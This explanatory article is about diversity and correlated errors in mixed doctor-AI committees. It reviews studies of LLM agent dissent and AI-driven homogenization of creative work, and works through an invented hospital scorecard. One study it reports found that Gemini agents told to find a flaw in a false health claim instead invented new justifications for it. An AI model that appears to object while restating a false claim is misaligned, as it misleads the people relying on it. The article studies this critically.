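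To find out why, Arman measured the answers in two ways. The first converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how tightly the five answers cluster. After the instruction to dissent, the answers spread out in both models. The second is a judge's score for the group's stance, from −3 (firmly endorses the false claim) to +3 (firmly rejects it). The judge had instructions to ignore differences between arguments for the same conclusion. On average, the GPT groups moved 4.1 points towards the truth and the Gemini groups moved 1.3.

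Arman also had a model sort 160 individual answers given after the instruction. The GPT agents conceded that the claim was false in 49% of their answers and restated it in another form in 24%. The Gemini agents conceded in 2% and restated the claim in 94%. When told to find a flaw in the lemon claim, the Gemini agents instead explained the nonexistent cure in several ways, attributing it to alkalinity, acidity, or the body's recycling of its own cells.

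Both models are old now, and Arman doesn't extend the results to other models from the same companies. The stance figures come from only 15 interventions in the GPT groups and 12 in the Gemini groups. Answers may have spread out partly because they were returning to normal, since the software intervened when they were unusually alike. The Gemini groups endorsed the false claims more firmly before the correction, so they had further to move. The main judge was itself GPT-4o mini, but a Gemini judge also found no gain for the Gemini groups, so judge bias is an unlikely explanation.

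The hospital can run a small version of the test on its own agents. It would take an old protocol that turned out to be harmful, tell the agents it is known to be safe, let them discuss it, and then give them the patients' results. It would then count how many agents drop the claim and how many find a new reason to keep it. If most find new reasons, the hospital should not rely on those agents to raise objections, however varied their arguments sound.

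### How diversity changes as AI use grows

A committee's agents may affect its diversity little at first but more as doctors come to rely on them. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) modelled this change for whole populations in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*. They collected short stories and scientific hypotheses (for example, about why the stars might be disappearing one by one) from people working alone, AI agents, and people and agents working together in several ways. They define the diversity of a set as the average difference in meaning between two randomly chosen members.

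The model has four inputs besides the diversity of people's own work, *H*:

- diversity among the agents' results, *A*
- the difference between the agents' results and people's, *B*
- the adoption rate, which is the share of people who use the AI
- the agents' influence, from 0 if joint work resembles what people do alone to 1 if it resembles what the agents do alone

Multiplying adoption by influence gives *w*, the share of all results that are in effect the agents'. Two results picked at random may both come from people, both from agents, or one from each, so

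diversity = (1 − *w*)² × *H* + 2*w*(1 − *w*) × *B* + *w*² × *A*

For agents that differ from people but closely resemble one another, *H*, *B* and *A* might be 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. If half the people use the AI and its influence is 0.5, *w* is 0.25 and diversity is 0.61, slightly higher than the 0.6 without AI. If everyone uses it and its influence is 0.9, *w* is 0.9 and diversity falls to 0.29. A group could therefore see diversity rise when it first brings in AI agents and conclude too early that they are harmless.

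Nguyen and colleagues rearranged this formula and fitted two of its constants to the data. They then predicted diversity for each way of working from data on the others. The typical error was 0.031 with the adoption rate alone, 0.022 with *A* and *B* added, and 0.016 with influence added as well.

Using the fitted model for stories, Nguyen and colleagues found that diversity responds more to the difference between agents and people (*B*) than to diversity among agents (*A*). Most of this follows from the formula. When *w* is 0.25, raising *B* by 0.1 adds 0.0375 to diversity, while raising *A* by 0.1 adds about 0.006. *B* has the larger weight whenever *w* is below two thirds. The study compared the two at an adoption rate of one half, where *w* cannot exceed one half, so the finding follows almost directly from the chosen setting. When agents produce nearly everything, diversity among them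 matters more than their difference from people.

The same reasoning applies to the committee if we count pairs of members. Its four doctors and three agents form 21 pairs, of which 12 contain a doctor and an agent, 6 contain two doctors and 3 contain two agents. Making the agents think like the doctors affects four times as many pairs as making them think like each other.

The measure of diversity matched people's impressions well. Three readers grouped the hypotheses in each set of 20 by idea. They found an average of 7.5 ideas in sets written by people, 1.8 in sets from GPT-5.4 alone, and 7.2 in sets from ten models that played many invented characters. Earlier attempts to restore variety with characters worked much less well, perhaps because they didn't also mix models.

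Nguyen and colleagues simulated rising adoption by mixing results from people who worked with AI and people who worked without it. In a smaller test where participants chose whether to use the AI, diversity was within 0.03 of what mixing predicted. The study did not follow anyone for months, and the model does not directly cover changes over time, such as people thinking differently after a year with an AI adviser.

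### What creative tasks show about decisions

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* adds that the timing of AI help matters. 644 writers invented metaphors for experiences such as a boring class. Some worked alone, some received ideas from GPT-4o first, and some thought of a metaphor themselves and then had the model help them explain it. The table gives each metaphor's average similarity to the rest of its pool, so lower figures mean more variety.

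| Writers | No AI | AI gives ideas | AI refines the writer's idea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

AI ideas made both pools more uniform and nearly erased the non-native speakers' greater variety. AI help with the explanation had little effect on the variety of metaphors, although the explanations became more alike. Readers who didn't know how each metaphor was written rated those based on AI ideas as more apt on average, so each writer had a reason to use AI ideas even though they made the pool more uniform. Doshi and Hauser (2024) had found the same conflict with short stories in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. Careful design may avoid it. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025)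 repeated their experiment in modified form with varied AI personas, and stories written with AI were no more alike than those written without it. That study had only 97 writers.

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 19 studies with 61 results and found that people who used AI produced more similar work. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the effect size as *d* = 0.334, about a third of the typical spread between results. An earlier review, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), put the loss of diversity at 0.863, but it drew on only four studies, so the larger set deserves more weight.

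The effect was strongest for ideas that had to solve a defined problem. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, contrasts improving public transport with listing unusual uses for a paperclip. Rewriting a discharge protocol is much more like the transport problem. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using AI, though few studies tested this.

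These experiments measure how varied a collection of separate contributions is. The contributors didn't have to agree on anything, and a metaphor for a boring class can't be wrong the way an estimated complication rate can. So the results don't show whether a more varied group makes better decisions. However, people who saw the AI's ideas first ended up with more similar ideas, which supports having doctors record a first judgement before they read anything the agents have written.

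### A scorecard for ten past protocols

The hospital can now judge the committee on its last ten protocols. It needs to know how each would have turned out, which for rejected protocols it has to learn from pilots or from hospitals that adopted them. In this invented record, the committee needed five approvals to accept a protocol. The doctors are the chair, a surgeon, an anaesthetist and a junior doctor. Some doctors changed their verdicts during discussion, and the agents kept theirs.

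| Protocol | Compared with present treatment | Members whose first judgement was wrong | Final approvals | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Better | Junior doctor | 7 | Accept |
| 2 | Worse | Surgeon, agent 1 | 1 | Reject |
| 3 | Better | Chair, agent 2 | 6 | Accept |
| 4 | Worse | Agents 1 and 2 | 3 | Reject |
| 5 | Better | Surgeon, junior doctor, agent 3 | 4 | Reject (wrong) |
| 6 | Worse | Anaesthetist | 1 | Reject |
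| 7 | Better | Agent 2 | 6 | Accept |
| 8 | Worse | Chair, surgeon, junior doctor | 2 | Reject |
| 9 | Better | Anaesthetist, agent 1 | 6 | Accept |
| 10 | Worse | Agent 3 | 1 | Reject |

The members were right in 52 of their 70 first judgements (74%), and the committee was right on nine of ten protocols.

Two members fail together when both are wrong on the same protocol, so three members who are wrong on one protocol count as three joint failures. Across the ten protocols, there were 10 joint failures. If errors were unrelated, the expected number for each pair would be the product of the two members' error counts divided by ten. Added up over all pairs, this gives about 14, so these members failed together no more often than chance would predict.

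**Private facts.** On the forms for first judgements, 24 facts appeared on only one member's list. According to the minutes, 12 of them (50%) came up in the discussion.

**Reliance on the agents.** A doctor's first judgement differed from the majority of the agents 14 times, and the doctor switched to the agents' view in 6 of those cases (43%). The hospital should split this figure by whether the agents were right, because neither a high nor a low rate is good in itself. Doctors switched in five of the ten cases where the agents were right and in one of the four where they were wrong.

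Doctors lost the final vote six times, each time because they wanted a protocol that the committee rejected. Patient records show that they followed the committee's decision in three of those cases and used parts of the rejected protocol in the other three.

The committee was also complementary. Its one mistake was a wrong rejection, which leads to 8 avoidable complications by the hospital's earlier estimate. Based on first judgements, the agents voting alone would have wrongly accepted protocol 4, leading to 24 complications. The doctors alone, with three approvals out of four needed, would have accepted protocol 8 and rejected protocol 5, leading to 32. The committee's gain over the agents, the better of the two groups, is therefore 24 − 8 = 16 avoided complications. If the committee took 40 more hours of doctors' time than letting the agents decide, and the hospital asks for 0.2 avoided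 complications per hour, the net gain is 16 − 0.2 × 40 = 8.

### When cooperation rises and diversity falls

Before the next ten protocols, the committee makes one change. An agent writes a summary of the evidence, and everyone reads it before recording a first judgement. Meetings get shorter and the members like the change. As before, five of the protocols are better than the present treatment and five are worse.

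On three of these protocols, nobody is wrong at first, and on five others only one member is. On protocol 14, everyone except the anaesthetist wrongly judges that the protocol is better, and the committee accepts it. On protocol 17, the surgeon, the junior doctor and two agents wrongly judge that it is worse. The chair and the anaesthetist are right at first but then adopt the agents' view, and the committee rejects the protocol.

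| Measure | First ten protocols | Second ten protocols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First judgements that were right | 52 of 70 (74%) | 55 of 70 (79%) |
| Committee decisions that were right | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Avoidable complications from wrong decisions | 8 | 32 |
| Pairs that failed together (expected if unrelated) | 10 (14) | 21 (10) |
| Private facts disclosed | 12 of 24 (50%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
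| Disagreements in which a doctor adopted the agents' view | 6 of 14 (43%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Opposed decisions that doctors carried out | 3 of 6 (50%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |

Percentages for disclosure and follow-through need to be reported with their raw counts. A hospital that looked only at individual accuracy, disclosure and follow-through would conclude that the committee was doing well, because members are more accurate, share most of what they know and carry out every decision. But the share of private facts disclosed rose because members had fewer private facts to begin with, and only 8 reached the discussion, compared with 12 before. The perfect follow-through record rests on a single opposing vote.

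The committee has also lost its complementarity, as its seven members no longer correct one another on the protocols where correction matters. The doctors alone, the agents alone and the full committee would each have made the same two mistakes, resulting in 32 complications.

Ten protocols are too few to prove any of this. A fall from nine right decisions to eight could easily be luck, and 15 of the 21 joint failures come from protocol 14. The scorecard is more useful for helping the chair choose which file to reopen. When she rereads the forms for protocol 14, she finds six differently worded reasons for approval that all depend on one trial, which the summary described first. The anaesthetist had raised a drug interaction that the summary left out, but the others thought the interaction was minor.

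It also helps to sort the joint failures by type of pair.

| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Joint failures, first ten | Joint failures, second ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two doctors | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Two agents | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| A doctor and an agent | 12 | 5 | 13 |

Most of the increase is in doctor-agent pairs, which suggests that the doctors have started to make the agents' mistakes. Replacing one agent with a different model would do little to prevent this, because the doctors would still get the evidence from a single summary.

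The committee should therefore go back to recording first judgements before members read the summary. It could also give each doctor a source that the agents haven't summarised, such as ward notes, incident reports or calls from patients at home. It has no reason to give up its shared goal, its definition of a complication or its habit of asking for private facts, because none of these changed between the two periods. The chair should keep the scorecard out of members' appraisals, since anyone can look more independent by recording an odd first judgement.

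To test whether the summary was the cause, the chair could toss a coin for each of the next twenty protocols and circulate the summary before first judgements on heads and after them on tails. With about ten protocols in each group, only a large difference in joint failures would be distinguishable from chance, but a difference as large as the one between 10 and 21 would at least justify holding the summary until after first judgements while the hospital collects more cases.
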